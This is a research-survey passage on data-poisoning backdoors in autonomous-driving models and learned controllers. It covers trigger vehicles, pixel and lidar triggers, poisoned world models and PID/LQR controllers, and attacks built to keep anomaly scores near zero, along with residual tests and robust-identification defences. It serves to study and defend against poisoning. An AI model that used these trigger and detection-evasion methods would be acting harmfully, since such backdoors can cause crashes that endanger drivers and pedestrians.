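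### Other vehicles as the trigger

Later experiments planted backdoors in models that drive the car. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) attacked five simulated driving agents trained by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded trips and scores, called rewards, for how well each trip went. The trigger was the movements of two other cars. In one version, the two cars pass the agent's car at the same moment, one on each side. The planted response was to swerve left or brake suddenly.

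The researchers poisoned 10% of the data. The table gives the share of trips that the agent failed to complete when the planted response was a left swerve. The ranges cover three triggers.

| Roads | Clean agent | Poisoned agent, no trigger | Poisoned agent, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 90–100% |
| Medium | 23% | 15–34% | 73–100% |
| Hard | 18% | 21–33% | 56–100% |

These results are for the training method that drove best. The attack did not work on an agent that simply copied the recorded actions, which failed 35% of trips on the hard roads without the trigger and 31% with it.

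Agents also tended to respond to events that resembled the trigger, such as a single car passing. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by adding an equal number of trips that combined these similar events with normal driving. The failure rate during such events fell from between 78% and 100% to 13% or less. An attacker with the van could do the same by uploading ordinary drives behind other vans. Those logs would be entirely accurate, so no test should reject them.

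Smoothing out sudden changes in the recorded actions cut the failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the planted response was braking, but did not lower it when the response was a swerve. A training method that limits and blurs each example's influence did not lower the failure rate for either response.

The researchers also trained an agent only on trips with a low safety cost, a score that counts dangerous outcomes. The poisoned trips had low costs, so they passed this filter, and the agent failed 71% to 92% of trips when the trigger appeared. This result is the most relevant to the van. A filter that removes dangerous driving would probably keep the staged log, because braking needlessly without hitting anything looks like safe driving.

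Chen and colleagues assume an attacker at a company that labels driving data, with access to the whole dataset, who can rewrite actions and rewards. This attacker is more powerful than an ordinary contributor.

### Edits to camera and lidar data

Behavioural cloning trains a model to copy what a driver did in each situation. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on this method in a simple racing game. They put a red square, three pixels wide, in the corner of some images in which the driver accelerated, and left the driver's actions unchanged. With 2.3% of the dataset poisoned, the model chose to accelerate in 96% of images with the square, compared with a baseline of 31%. Its average score without the square was 839, almost the same as the clean model's 841, so the score did not reveal the poisoning.

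The damage depended on when the square appeared. Showing it at 100 random moments lowered one model's average score from 833 to 795, because accelerating on a straight road is usually fine. When it appeared at moments where the model would otherwise almost certainly have chosen another action, the score fell to about −4,700.

The model learned to associate a true action with something in the picture. A contributor might create the same association without editing anything, by accelerating whenever a certain object was in view. Kalra and colleagues mention physical objects as a possible trigger but did not test them or try to screen the data.

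In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned a video world model that predicts the next few frames of a driving scene. A second model uses these predictions to plan the car's path. They pasted an oncoming delivery rider into the first four frames of some clips and left the next four unchanged, so the rider vanished.

| Share of clips poisoned | Rider vanishes from the prediction | Rider vanishes and the planned path continues ahead |
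|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 86.2% |

Predictions and planned paths for ordinary scenes did not get worse. Even a rider in different-coloured clothes caused the full failure in about 25% of tests. Shuai and colleagues measured planned paths, not collisions, and did not test any screening. Their poisoned clips do contain an inconsistency, because the pasted-in rider vanishes between frames. The cars that recorded nuScenes also had lidar, which would show no rider where one had been pasted in.

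*Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) proposes an attack that is closer to a staged one. Someone would fix an object to real cars, and data-collection vehicles would then record those cars and label them correctly. The experiment instead added points to existing lidar scans. After only 16 of 3,260 training frames (0.5%) were poisoned, 73% of pedestrians and cyclists with the trigger were misclassified as cars.

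A random ball of points, added to the training and test scans in the same way, turned 42% of pedestrians and cyclists into cars and hid the rest, so much of the disruption did not depend on the trigger's design. Detection accuracy on clean scans also fell from about 64 to 58, which a developer would probably notice. The added points do not block the laser as a solid object would, so a scan could show points directly behind them. A real object would not produce this clue, but Parsons and Li leave the physical version to future work.

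### Small changes to the data behind a controller

A car also needs software that turns a plan into pedal and steering commands. If the plan is to stay 20 metres behind the car ahead, a controller works out how hard to brake or accelerate. These controllers are much simpler than neural networks. A common type, the PID controller, adds three terms:

u = K₁e + K₂(sum of past e × T) + K₃(change in e ÷ T)

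Here u is the command, e is the difference between the measured and desired distance, and T is the time between measurements. The three K values set how strongly the controller reacts to the current error, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. Another common type, the LQR controller, multiplies several measurements by fixed values chosen to balance accuracy against effort. Engineers can tune both types from logs of the commands a car received and how it responded.

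Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues found in *BADControl* that small changes to those logs can plant a backdoor in both types. The poisoned controllers overreact to disturbances that repeat at a particular frequency, much as a swing goes higher if someone pushes it at the right moments. Otherwise the car keeps a safe distance and looks normal.

The cruise control tests took place in a driving simulator at 72 to 104 km/h. The trigger was the attacker's car repeatedly speeding up and slowing down. A second car, with a clean controller, followed it and copied the rhythm, and the victim's car behind ran into the second car. The attacker's car was not involved in the crash.

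| Victim's controller | Attacker's maximum acceleration | Crashes with clean controller | Crashes with poisoned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.5–3 m/s² | 0% | 33% |
| PID | 3.5–5 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| LQR | 0.5–3 m/s² | 0% | 78% |
| LQR | 3.5–5 m/s² | 0% | 100% |

In one run, the victim kept braking after the car ahead had sped up, then accelerated to 100 km/h as the car ahead slowed again, and hit it while travelling about 19 km/h faster. Moderate random variation in the attacker's acceleration did not change the number of crashes, so the trigger did not have to be exact. In laboratory tests with small robot vehicles, the poisoned controller also crashed in half the tests with the gentlest trigger and in all the tests with stronger ones, while the clean controller never crashed.

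In the lane-keeping tests, patches on the road disturbed the car's estimate of where its lane was. 62% of the car's width crossed the lane line with a poisoned PID controller, and 43% with a poisoned LQR controller. The figure was 0% with clean controllers, partly because Burbano and colleagues chose a disturbance just strong enough to bring a clean car to the line. The comparison still shows that the same disturbance pushed the car much further when the controller was poisoned.

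Burbano and colleagues measured the strength of the backdoor by the H∞ norm, the largest amplification of a disturbance at any frequency. For a lane-keeping LQR controller, the norm was 1 with clean data, so the car's response was no larger than the disturbance. Changing 10% of the data by at most 0.1% of the largest value in the dataset raised the norm to 2.5. When they limited the changes to 0.04%, altering 10% of the data raised it only to 1.1, but altering half raised it to 3.

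The limit on the size of these changes does not prove that they would pass a residual test, because the limit is relative to the largest value in the data, whereas a residual test compares a change with the sensor's ordinary error. Suppose the largest value is 100 km/h, so no speed changes by more than 0.1 km/h. If the speed sensor has a standard deviation of 2 km/h, the change is at most a twentieth of a standard deviation, and no single reading would reveal it. If the standard deviation is 0.01 km/h, the same change could be ten standard deviations. The result also depends on how the changes fit together, since only the part that disagrees with the model affects the residual. Burbano and colleagues did not run a residual test on the altered logs, so it is not known whether the changes would pass one.

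Controller data may be the easier case for such a test, because these controllers depend on how a car responds to commands rather than on when a driver chooses to brake. That response follows from the car's physics, which engineers know fairly well before they see any logs. The staged braking behind the van obeys the same physics, so training on it should not corrupt the controller. To corrupt such a controller, an attacker generally has to falsify measurements. Harmful data is therefore inconsistent, at least in principle, though the inconsistency may be too small to find.

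### Defences for a poisoned controller

Burbano and colleagues checked whether testing the finished controllers would reveal the backdoor. They used Acero, a program that drives the attacker's car in simulation and searches for manoeuvres that cause a crash. They ran it 30 times on each poisoned controller, which took over 15 hours per controller. It found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR controller.

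This is weaker evidence of stealth than it seems. At every step, Acero picks the action that brings the other two cars closest to a collision, but the trigger works by first moving them further from a collision. A search that planned further ahead might do better. These controllers also have so few parameters that an engineer with a model of the car could directly calculate the amplification at every frequency, and a sharp peak should stand out. Developers have no equally simple calculation for a neural network with millions of parameters.

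Burbano and colleagues also tested two ways of tuning the controller that do not require finding the poisoned data. One, regularisation, penalises large parameter values during tuning, so that small changes in the data affect the result less.

| Poisoned controller | Largest amplification | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
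| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

(The paper does not explain why the poisoned lane-keeping LQR controller has a value of 1.9 here and 2.5 in the test of how much data to alter.)

Regularisation failed completely for the LQR cruise controller, where the backdoor was strongest. The penalty applies directly to a PID controller's three K values, but in an LQR controller it applies to intermediate quantities, and the rest of the calculation can still produce a sharp peak. The table shows the defence at its best because it gives the lowest amplification across all the penalty strengths tried. A very strong penalty pushes a PID controller's K values towards zero, and a controller with values of zero does nothing.

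The other defence, robust optimisation, is for LQR controllers. It selects the controller that performs best on the collected data from those whose amplification would stay below a chosen limit for every dataset within a given distance of the collected one. Because there are infinitely many such datasets, Burbano and colleagues used a theorem from control theory to replace the individual checks with a single condition that ordinary software can handle. Amplification is guaranteed to stay below the limit if the attacker changed no value by more than the assumed amount. In simulations, the resulting controller behaved much like a clean one, and the attacker could not cause a crash.

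The guarantee covers only small changes to each value, up to a limit the developer has to guess. It does not cover the van's needless braking, which changes the recorded speed by 30 km/h compared with a normal drive. A limit large enough to include that change would rule out nearly every useful controller. The method also relies on a simple linear model of the car, and there is no equivalent for a network that learns from video.

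### Altered records and staged drives

All seven experiments used altered records, though some left much of the record true. The last column of the table lists where a consistency check might find an inconsistency.

| Study | What stayed true | What the researchers falsified | Possible inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaoud and colleagues | The road map | Paths of some vehicles | Turns that leave the road |
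| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | The limits on how a car can steer | A vehicle's path and the lanes | Lanes that differ from an independent map |
| Chen and colleagues | Movements of the trigger cars, in simulation | The victim's actions and rewards | Steering that does not match the car's motion |
| Kalra and colleagues | The driver's actions | A few pixels | A patch that stays still as the scene moves |
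| Shuai and colleagues | The later frames | A rider in the earlier frames | A rider who vanishes |
| Parsons and Li | The labels | Added lidar points | Points visible behind a solid object |
| Burbano and colleagues | Most of the logged values | Some commands and measurements | Responses that do not fit the car's physics |

Apart from the off-road check by Messaoud and colleagues, these are untested possibilities. None of the six studies of prediction, driving and control ran a residual test on its poisoned data, so they cannot show that poisoned logs would evade one. A good test might catch several of these attacks.

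A staged drive would contain none of the inconsistencies in the last column. Messaoud and colleagues note that an attacker could record their own driving to serve as both the trigger and the response, but they generated theirs from formulas, so the case for taking staged drives seriously rests partly on reasoning. A real drive and an edited log that contain the same values have the same effect on the model, because training software uses only the data. It is uncertain whether an attacker could stage enough drives, in enough different conditions, to match what the researchers produced by editing.

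That depends heavily on the size of the dataset. The nuScenes recordings last about five and a half hours in total, so 5% of them is only 17 minutes of driving. The same share of NATIX's 153,000 hours would be 7,650 hours, and even 0.5% would be 765 hours, or about 19 weeks of full-time driving. If the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, staging therefore takes little driving for a small dataset used to adapt an existing model, but a lot for a very large one. Going by the van calculation, a rare trigger might need far less, because the staged clips compete only with honest clips of the same situation. These experiments do not show which is closer to the truth for a large driving model.

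## When the model used for checking is learned from the suspect data

A developer might train a model of driver behaviour on all the uploaded logs, then use it to find logs that do not fit. In the earlier example of the marked van, hard braking is rare in the honest clips, so a model trained only on those would flag a staged clip. If the training set also includes the attacker's clips, the model would treat them as normal and instead flag the 19 honest clips in which the driver did not brake hard.

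A grid operator does not have this problem, because tampering with a meter does not change circuit laws or the wiring diagram. Control engineers have studied the harder case, in which the model itself has to come from the suspect data. Most of their results are for linear systems:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

Here x(k) is the state at time step k, such as a car's speed and its gap to the car ahead. u(k) is the set of commands, such as pedal positions, and y(k) is the set of sensor readings. A describes how the state changes without commands, B describes how commands affect it, and C describes what each sensor measures, as the matrix H does for a power grid.

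### Two identical logs

If engineers know none of these matrices and an attacker can alter even one channel, no test of the dataset alone is guaranteed to detect the attack. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) proved this in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* by constructing a clean dataset and a poisoned one that are identical.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind another. If its sensor measures the gap and nobody alters the reading, the log records 30 metres. If the sensor instead reports the gap plus the distance the car travels in half a second, it outputs 40 metres, but an attacker can subtract 10 so that the log again records 30. The attacker can make this correction at every moment because the log also contains the car's speed.

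The two logs are identical in every channel, so software can't reject the tampered log without also rejecting the untampered one.

The tampering is harmful even though 30 metres is the true gap. A controller designed from the log treats the sensor's output as the gap, but on the road that output is still 10 metres too high. If the controller tries to stay 30 metres behind the car ahead, it will settle at 20 metres.

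For the general proof, let yᵢ be a channel the attacker can alter, yⱼ a channel that is not always zero, and α any positive number. In the poisoned case, sensor i measures yᵢ + αyⱼ and the attacker adds −αyⱼ, so the recorded value is yᵢ. The car moves the same way in the clean and poisoned cases, so A and B are the same and only C differs. The poisoned system also meets the usual technical conditions for a valid model, so an engineer has no mathematical reason to dismiss it.

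Shinohara and colleagues tried this attack on a simulated cart balancing a pole. Sensors measured the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle. The attacker subtracted the position from the stored speed. A standard controller that plans directly from past recordings lost control in all 20 trials.

### Why counting the altered channels does not help

In a power grid, software can detect an attack on a few meters if enough other meters measure the same part of the network. Limiting the attacker to a few channels does not help here, because the attack on the gap sensor alters only one.

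Suppose three sensors report 60, 60 and 75 km/h. If the developer knows that all three should report the actual speed, at least one reading is wrong, probably the third. If the developer does not know how the sensors are calibrated, the third may be working normally and always report 1.25 times the speed. Seven more sensors reporting 60 would not settle the question, because redundancy is useful only when engineers know how the readings should be related.

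Shinohara and colleagues also proved that unprotected data cannot improve a worst-case guarantee. For any system that fits the protected channels, some attack would explain the difference between the values in the unprotected channels and the values that system would have produced. The unprotected data therefore rule out none of these systems, and an engineer who wants a guarantee against every possible attack loses nothing by discarding them. The engineer also cannot guarantee that an unprotected quantity, such as the gap, will stay within a safe limit.

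A company that relies on strangers' logs may still be able to use them, because the standard here is extremely demanding. It assumes that the attacker knows the whole system and may have changed every unprotected value by any amount. Shinohara and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker is unrealistic and use the assumption to study the worst case. The logs can still improve the model on average if most of them are honest.

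### What clean data add

The proof covers only tests that use the stored dataset by itself. Measurements that the attacker cannot reach can separate the two cases.

Suppose the car in the example also has a lidar that measures the gap, and the developer keeps the lidar and speed records in protected storage. The developer later takes a car with the same equipment on a test drive and finds that the suspect sensor always reports the lidar gap plus the distance the car travels in half a second. By that rule, the reading in the old log should be 40 metres, but it is 30, so someone has subtracted 10.

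Shinohara and colleagues prove that engineers can recover the original data exactly in this way, except for a short stretch at the start. Exact recovery requires that the protected channels are enough to determine the full state, that the later commands vary enough to reveal the whole relation, and that the measurements contain no noise. In the cart simulation, their controller used only the protected data at first, then repaired the rest and used all the data. It briefly broke the cart's speed limit at the start but kept to all the limits afterwards. A controller that used only protected data throughout followed its target well but broke the speed limit more than once.

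The method in *Secure Data Reconstruction* (2025) for repairing attacked recordings similarly needs an unaltered reference recording, and recovery is impossible without one.

A developer could make reference recordings with its own test cars. These would reveal more about equipment than about people, since a few drives can show how a dashcam measures distance but not how thousands of strangers normally brake. The protected channels must also be secure against the contributor. Encrypting the company's archive prevents an intruder from editing old logs, but it doesn't prevent a contributor from changing a log before uploading it.

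### Testing how well a learned model fits

Engineers without clean data can still examine the residuals of the model they fitted to the suspect data. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) studies how much these residuals reveal about poisoning for models fitted by least squares.

One attack replaces the recorded commands with unrelated ones of the same general kind, as if someone had swapped the pedal records of two trips. The false record looks normal by itself but has no connection with the car's motion. In Russo's example, the true effect of a command is 0.5, but the estimate tends towards zero as the false record gets longer. A controller based on this model would be designed as if the pedal did nothing.

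A partial F-test can detect the swap. The software fits the model with and without the commands and calculates how much including them reduces the sum of squared residuals. If the commands have no effect, the F-statistic is usually around 1. With 1,000 time steps, it was 233 for the unaltered data and 0.15 for the altered data. The low value is suspicious only because engineers already know that pedals affect speed, since a car with a disconnected pedal could have produced the same data.

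A test on the total squared residual is more general. Russo proved that an attack chosen without regard to the noise in the data cannot reduce this total on average, and normally increases it. Engineers who know the size of the noise can therefore check whether the total is too large. In a simulation with 200 time steps, this test easily detected an attack that changed the data only slightly.

But an attacker who has the whole dataset can design changes to pass the tests. Russo searched for changes that distorted the model as much as possible while keeping the total residual, the F-statistic and the correlations between residuals close to their original values. With each limit set at 5%, the average error in A was about 2, and the tests showed no sign of an anomaly. In the worst case, an error of that size makes a prediction one step ahead wrong by about twice the size of the state.

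The search was tailored to those tests, so a different test might have caught the changes. Russo recommends combining statistical tests with prior knowledge of the system, because each can make up for the other's mistakes.

### Poisoned data that fit a different system

Poisoned data can fit a false system as well as honest data fit the real one, so an attacker does not always need to trade off passing one test against passing another.

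Suppose the error in a car's following distance obeys this rule: next error = current error + command. An attacker alters the log so that it obeys another rule: next error = −current error + command. The altered log fits this false rule exactly, so every residual is zero. If the controller sets the command equal to the current error, the false rule predicts that the error will vanish in one step, but in the real car the error doubles at every step.

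Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, proved that an attacker can do this to any fully controllable linear system. The false system has A − 2I in place of A, where I is the identity matrix. Every controller that stabilises the false system destabilises the real one. The attacker needs the recorded data but need not know A, B or how the engineer will design the controller. If the shift were smaller than 2, at least one controller would stabilise both systems, so the attack could fail.

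Such a large shift should be easy to notice in a car. In the example, a following distance that is 5 metres too long becomes 5 metres too short at the next step if the command is zero. With ten measurements a second, that is a closing speed of 360 km/h. When Digge and colleagues poisoned 15 time steps of data from a simulated chemical reactor, the falsified values were also far from the real ones after a few steps and kept growing exponentially. They call the attack hard to detect because the data remain consistent with a valid system, but they did not test it against limits on what the real system could do. A rough limit on speed or acceleration would catch it in a driving log, even without an exact model of the car.

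Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, studied changes that need not produce such growth. Their detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a residual in standard deviations and allows for correlations between channels. The anomaly score adds up the squared distances over time, using the model that fits best among those the engineer considers possible:

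S = min Σ r(k)ᵀQ⁻¹r(k), where r(k) = x(k+1) − Ax(k) − Bu(k)

Q is the noise covariance, and the minimum is over the possible values of A and B. This is much like the sum J in a power grid, except that the software fits the model as well as the state.

The researchers considered attacks that multiply the state by a matrix and add a constant, both of which may change over time. They proved that such an attack preserves the score of every possible dataset only under these conditions:

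1. The attacker multiplies every state by the same matrix T and adds nothing.
2. T satisfies TᵀQ⁻¹T = Q⁻¹, which makes it a rotation or reflection once each quantity is expressed in terms of the noise.
3. T turns every A that the engineer considers possible into another possible one, and every impossible A into another impossible one.

The simplest such alteration reverses the sign of every value. When the car is 5 metres too far back, the log shows it 5 metres too close. The altered log fits a car that slows down when the driver presses the accelerator exactly as well as the original log fits the real car. A controller designed from the altered log would accelerate when the car was too close.

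Tsuboi and colleagues tested their attack on a benchmark model of a suspension system, using 15 time steps of noise-free data. They measured the damage by the closed-loop spectral radius, which is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks at each step with the controller running. Disturbances die out if this value is below 1, and the system is unstable if it is above 1. The last column of the table gives the overall difference between the altered and original data.

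| Data used to design the controller | Spectral radius | Anomaly score | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.924 | 0 | 0 |
| Random changes | 0.948 | 60,200 | 16.4 |
| Earlier attack, small changes | 1.143 | 3,010 | 1.5 |
| Earlier attack, larger changes | 1.234 | 22,100 | 21.4 |
| Tsuboi and colleagues' attack | 2.674 | almost 0 | 23.2 |

At 0.924, a disturbance shrinks by more than half in ten steps, which is one second in this model. At 1.234 it grows about eightfold, and at 2.674 about 19,000-fold. Unpoisoned data with the amount of noise assumed in the score would average about 36, so a sensible threshold would easily detect the earlier attack but miss the new one.

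The earlier attack limited only the size of each change, not the score, so its high scores are not surprising. However, it made the system unstable with much smaller changes. When Tsuboi and colleagues limited their attack to a change of 9.0, the spectral radius was 0.990 and the system stayed stable. In this experiment, an attacker could not destabilise the system with both small changes and a low score. A developer might therefore catch the new attack with other checks, though nobody can measure the size of a change directly without the original data.

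### When most contributors are honest

In all these attacks, the false data span the whole recording. A company with thousands of contributors might reasonably assume that most of its logs are genuine, and then it can learn a fairly accurate model without finding the false ones.

In *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise*, Kanakeri and Mitra (2025) divide the recordings into groups, fit a model to each group by least squares, and take the geometric median of the models, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of bad models cannot move this median very far.

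Suppose a developer divides 1,000 logs into 100 groups of ten and trains a model on each group. Twenty poisoned logs can spoil at most 20 groups, so at least 80 models are sound. But 60 poisoned logs could spoil 60 groups if each fell into a different one, and the median could be badly wrong even though only 6% of the logs were poisoned. With smaller groups, the method would tolerate more poisoned logs, but each group needs enough data to produce a usable model.

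Part of the guaranteed limit on the error is proportional to √η, where η is the fraction of poisoned recordings. This part does not shrink as the developer collects more recordings. Reducing η from 1% to 0.01% makes it ten times smaller.

Other methods deal with false values scattered through a single recording. *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) bounds the error when a fraction of the observations is false. *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (Kim and Lavaei, 2026) allows attacks at nearly half of all time steps, but the engineer must know C and restrict where the attacks can enter the system. Kim and Lavaei's software estimates how the system responds to commands, discards the steps with large residuals, and fits the model again.

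In the simulation, this gave accurate models when the software kept only readings that followed nine clean steps in a row. With seven, the models were inaccurate because effects of earlier attacks remained in the data. The result shows the value of knowing what the sensors measure, but the conditions were favourable. The attacks were far larger than the commands, and the sensors had no noise. The attacker also disturbed the system itself, which is more like pushing a car than editing its log.

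Smaller attacks are harder to separate from honest data. *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* (2026) finds that perfect separation requires every attack to be large compared with the noise. Reducing the noise does not always help, because random disturbances also help reveal how a system behaves. For example, data from a car driven at a steady speed on a flat road provide little information about its brakes.

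An honest majority may also do little against the staged drives behind the van. The staged clips are a tiny share of the dataset, but they make up most of the clips that show the marking. Kanakeri and Mitra's guarantee assumes that all honest recordings come from one linear system, so every honest log helps correct the same set of numbers. A neural network can learn a separate response to a rare situation, and honest logs of other situations may do little to correct that response.

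### What carries over to neural driving models

The proofs apply to linear systems, and most of the attackers in them know more than an ordinary contributor would.

| Study | What the attacker knows | What the engineer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Shinohara and colleagues | The whole system and all the data | Which channels are protected |
| Russo, hidden attack | The whole dataset and the tests | The size of the noise |
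| Digge and colleagues | The recorded data | Nothing about A or B |
| Tsuboi and colleagues | The true system and the detector | The noise, perhaps something about A, nothing about B |

Linear models are still relevant to cars because engineers use them to design simple cruise controllers, including the kind that Burbano and colleagues poisoned in a driving simulator. But none of the proofs covers a neural network that learns from video. The methods for shifting A or multiplying the state by T, and the guarantee for the median of many models, have no direct equivalent for such a network.

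The argument about identical logs still applies, because it does not depend on linear equations. If an honest situation and a poisoned one could produce the same data, no test of that data can tell them apart. For example, the marking might belong to a delivery company whose vans often stop without warning, so drivers have learned to brake early behind them. Honest logs of those drivers could be identical to staged ones.

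How often this would matter in practice is unknown. A neural network can fit many more patterns than a linear model, so an attacker may find it easier to teach it a false one. But an attacker cannot calculate the effect of a poisoned log on a large network as precisely as on a small linear system. The studies of linear systems cannot show which effect is stronger.

### What known vehicle physics rules out

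Developers know a good deal about cars before they see any logs, and they can use that knowledge to defeat several of these attacks. They know that pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster, so they can reject the log with its signs reversed. Tsuboi and colleagues' proof assumes that the engineer knows nothing about B, but this one fact about B rules out that example. The paper leaves tighter prior knowledge to future work, so it is not yet clear how much damage an attacker could do to a system whose physics the engineer knows fairly well.

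Developers can also find out what each sensor measures. If the specification says that a sensor reports only the gap, they can rule out the odd sensor in the example of the identical logs. If an attacker instead adds the distance the car travels in half a second to the readings of an ordinary gap sensor, the added distance shrinks by 2 metres every second when the car brakes at 4 m/s². The logged gap's rate of change is then wrong by 2 m/s. An independent measurement of the two cars' relative speed would expose the error, unless the attacker had changed that too.

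*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) uses known limits on sensor errors in a similar way. If one sensor can be wrong by at most 1 metre and another by at most 2, their readings of the same distance cannot differ by more than 3 metres unless one of them is compromised. Once the software has found one uncompromised sensor, it can reject any other whose reading differs from that sensor's by more than their combined limits. The limits come only from the sensors' specifications, so poisoned logs cannot affect them.

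A developer knows less exactly how a particular car will behave. A braking force that slows a 1,600 kg car at 3.0 m/s² slows it at only 2.4 m/s² when passengers and luggage bring it to 2,000 kg. A developer who does not know the load has to accept any value in between, and an attacker can make false changes within that range. Worn tyres, hills and wet roads widen it further. The developer could estimate these conditions from the log, but the contributor could have altered that data too.

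No physical law determines when a driver will brake, so checking that decision requires a model learned from drivers. A developer could keep staged clips out of this model by training it only on recordings from its own test cars. But a test fleet is much smaller than a network of contributors and might never encounter a van with the marking. The model would then have no examples of how people normally drive behind such a van, and the developer would have to guess whether the braking in the uploaded clips was unusual.

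## Why honest driving does not look like sensor noise

Even a developer with a clean model of normal driving would need a threshold for how much a log may differ from it, and drivers have no stated accuracy to base that threshold on, as meters do. An honest log can have a large residual because a sensor was wrong, the model of how people drive was wrong, or something rare really happened.

### Sensor errors

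A satellite receiver works out its position from measured distances to several satellites. Tall buildings block some signals and reflect others, which makes those distances wrong. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Improved GNSS Positioning in Urban Environments Using a Logistic Error Model*, recorded the errors at three sites in Hong Kong. Judging by their coordinates, the sites are within about half a kilometre of each other.

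| Site | Average distance error | Standard deviation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfront promenade | 0.3 m | 18 m | 35 m |
| Beside a high-rise | −13 m | 45 m | 75 m |
| Surrounded by high-rises | −57 m | 71 m | 132 m |

Suppose an engineer sets a threshold of three standard deviations at the waterfront, or about 55 metres. More than half of the distance errors among the high-rises exceed it.

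The errors also have heavier tails than a bell curve. A bell curve puts 0.27% of errors beyond three standard deviations and one in 1.7 million beyond five. Li and colleagues found a logistic curve more realistic. With the same standard deviation, it puts 0.86% beyond three and one in 4,300 beyond five.

Tunnels cause a different kind of error. A car doing 80 km/h takes 45 seconds to drive through a 1 km tunnel, and a phone with no satellite signal may have to estimate its position from its accelerometer. If the accelerometer reads 0.05 m/s² too high, the estimate is wrong by 50 metres at the end of the tunnel. The position then jumps when the signal returns, much as it would if someone had spliced two trips together.

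Poor calibration can make a whole log inconsistent. Software that estimates speed from how fast the road moves through the video needs to know the camera's height. If it assumes 1.2 metres and the camera is at 1.5, a car doing 100 km/h seems to be doing 80. NATIX's *From Dashcam to Data Pipeline* warns that files from the field may lack calibration data, timestamps or GPS coordinates.

### Errors in the model of how people drive

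Traffic researchers often use the Intelligent Driver Model, which predicts a driver's acceleration from the car's speed and the gap ahead:

a = α × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(αβ))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s is the gap to the car ahead, and s\* is the gap the driver wants. Δv is how fast the gap is closing. The other values describe the driver: maximum acceleration α, comfortable braking β, gap when stopped s₀, and preferred time gap T.

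Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, 40 metres behind another car at the same speed, when a child runs into the road. The driver brakes at 7 m/s² and stops in two seconds. The speedometer reading falls by 13.9 m/s, the accelerometer readings add up to the same change, and the GPS position advances by 14 metres. These measurements agree, so the vehicle-physics residual is small.

The driver model has no information about the child, so with v₀ at 60 km/h, α at 1.5 m/s², T at 1.5 seconds and s₀ at 2 metres, it predicts that the driver will accelerate at 0.3 m/s². The driver-behaviour residual is 7.3 m/s², or about 15 standard deviations if the model's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s².

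A swerve has the same effect. If the car turns at 21 degrees a second while doing 50 km/h, its sideways acceleration should be 5 m/s², and a working accelerometer will confirm it. But a model that assumes the driver will stay in lane will be wrong throughout the manoeuvre.

Measures of surprise also peak in real recordings. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) used a Waymo model that predicts a probability for each place a vehicle might be a moment later. In two events, a car suddenly cutting in and a car stopping abruptly during a right turn, the paper's measures of surprise peaked around the moment of the manoeuvre. The researchers chose both events because they were surprising, so the test doesn't show how often honest driving causes such peaks.

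Driver models are also imprecise in ordinary traffic. Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, fitted two models to recordings of city driving and found errors of 11% to 29%. Much of the error came from the same driver behaving differently at different times, so fitting a separate model to each contributor would not remove it.

These errors also persist over time. A driver following more closely than the model predicts will probably still be doing so a second later. Zhang, Wang and Sun (2023), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression*, found that residuals are correlated in time and recommend considering the past ten seconds of driving.

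Correlation between successive residuals can make a test that adds up their squares flag too much honest driving. Suppose a log has ten residuals a second, all of the expected size, with a correlation of 0.9 between each one and the next. If the software treats them as independent and sets a threshold that 5% of honest ten-second stretches should exceed, roughly a quarter will exceed it.

*NOVA* (2026), however, reports residuals very close to a bell curve for a model of ordinary car-following. It may therefore be reasonable to assume that noise in routine driving follows a bell curve, even though it is not reasonable to assume that the noise is independent.

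### Errors that many logs share

As with the three speed sources, shared errors make an average less accurate than it seems, and the gap widens with more reports. Suppose 100 phones each have a position error of 10 metres. If the errors are independent, the average is accurate to about 1 metre. If the errors of any two phones have a correlation of 0.25, the average is accurate only to about 5 metres, no better than the average from four independent phones.

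Cars that pass along the same street can share positioning errors because the same buildings reflect satellite signals to all of them. *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (2026) explains that these errors depend on the delay, strength and phase of the reflected signals, and can change quickly as the receiver or nearby surfaces move. Cars that pass at different times will therefore share only part of the error.

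Devices of the same type can share errors wherever they are. Suppose a firmware bug makes 100 phones report positions 15 metres too far east. Software that assumes independent errors will treat their average as accurate to within 1 metre. A new dashcam that is accurate to 2 metres and reports the correct position will then be 6.7 standard deviations from the average, so the software will flag the only correct device.

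The company that processes the logs can introduce shared errors too. *NOVA* uses a public set of vehicle recordings smoothed with a running average over 15 frames. If the original noise was independent from frame to frame, this smoothing gives the noise in neighbouring frames a correlation of 0.93.

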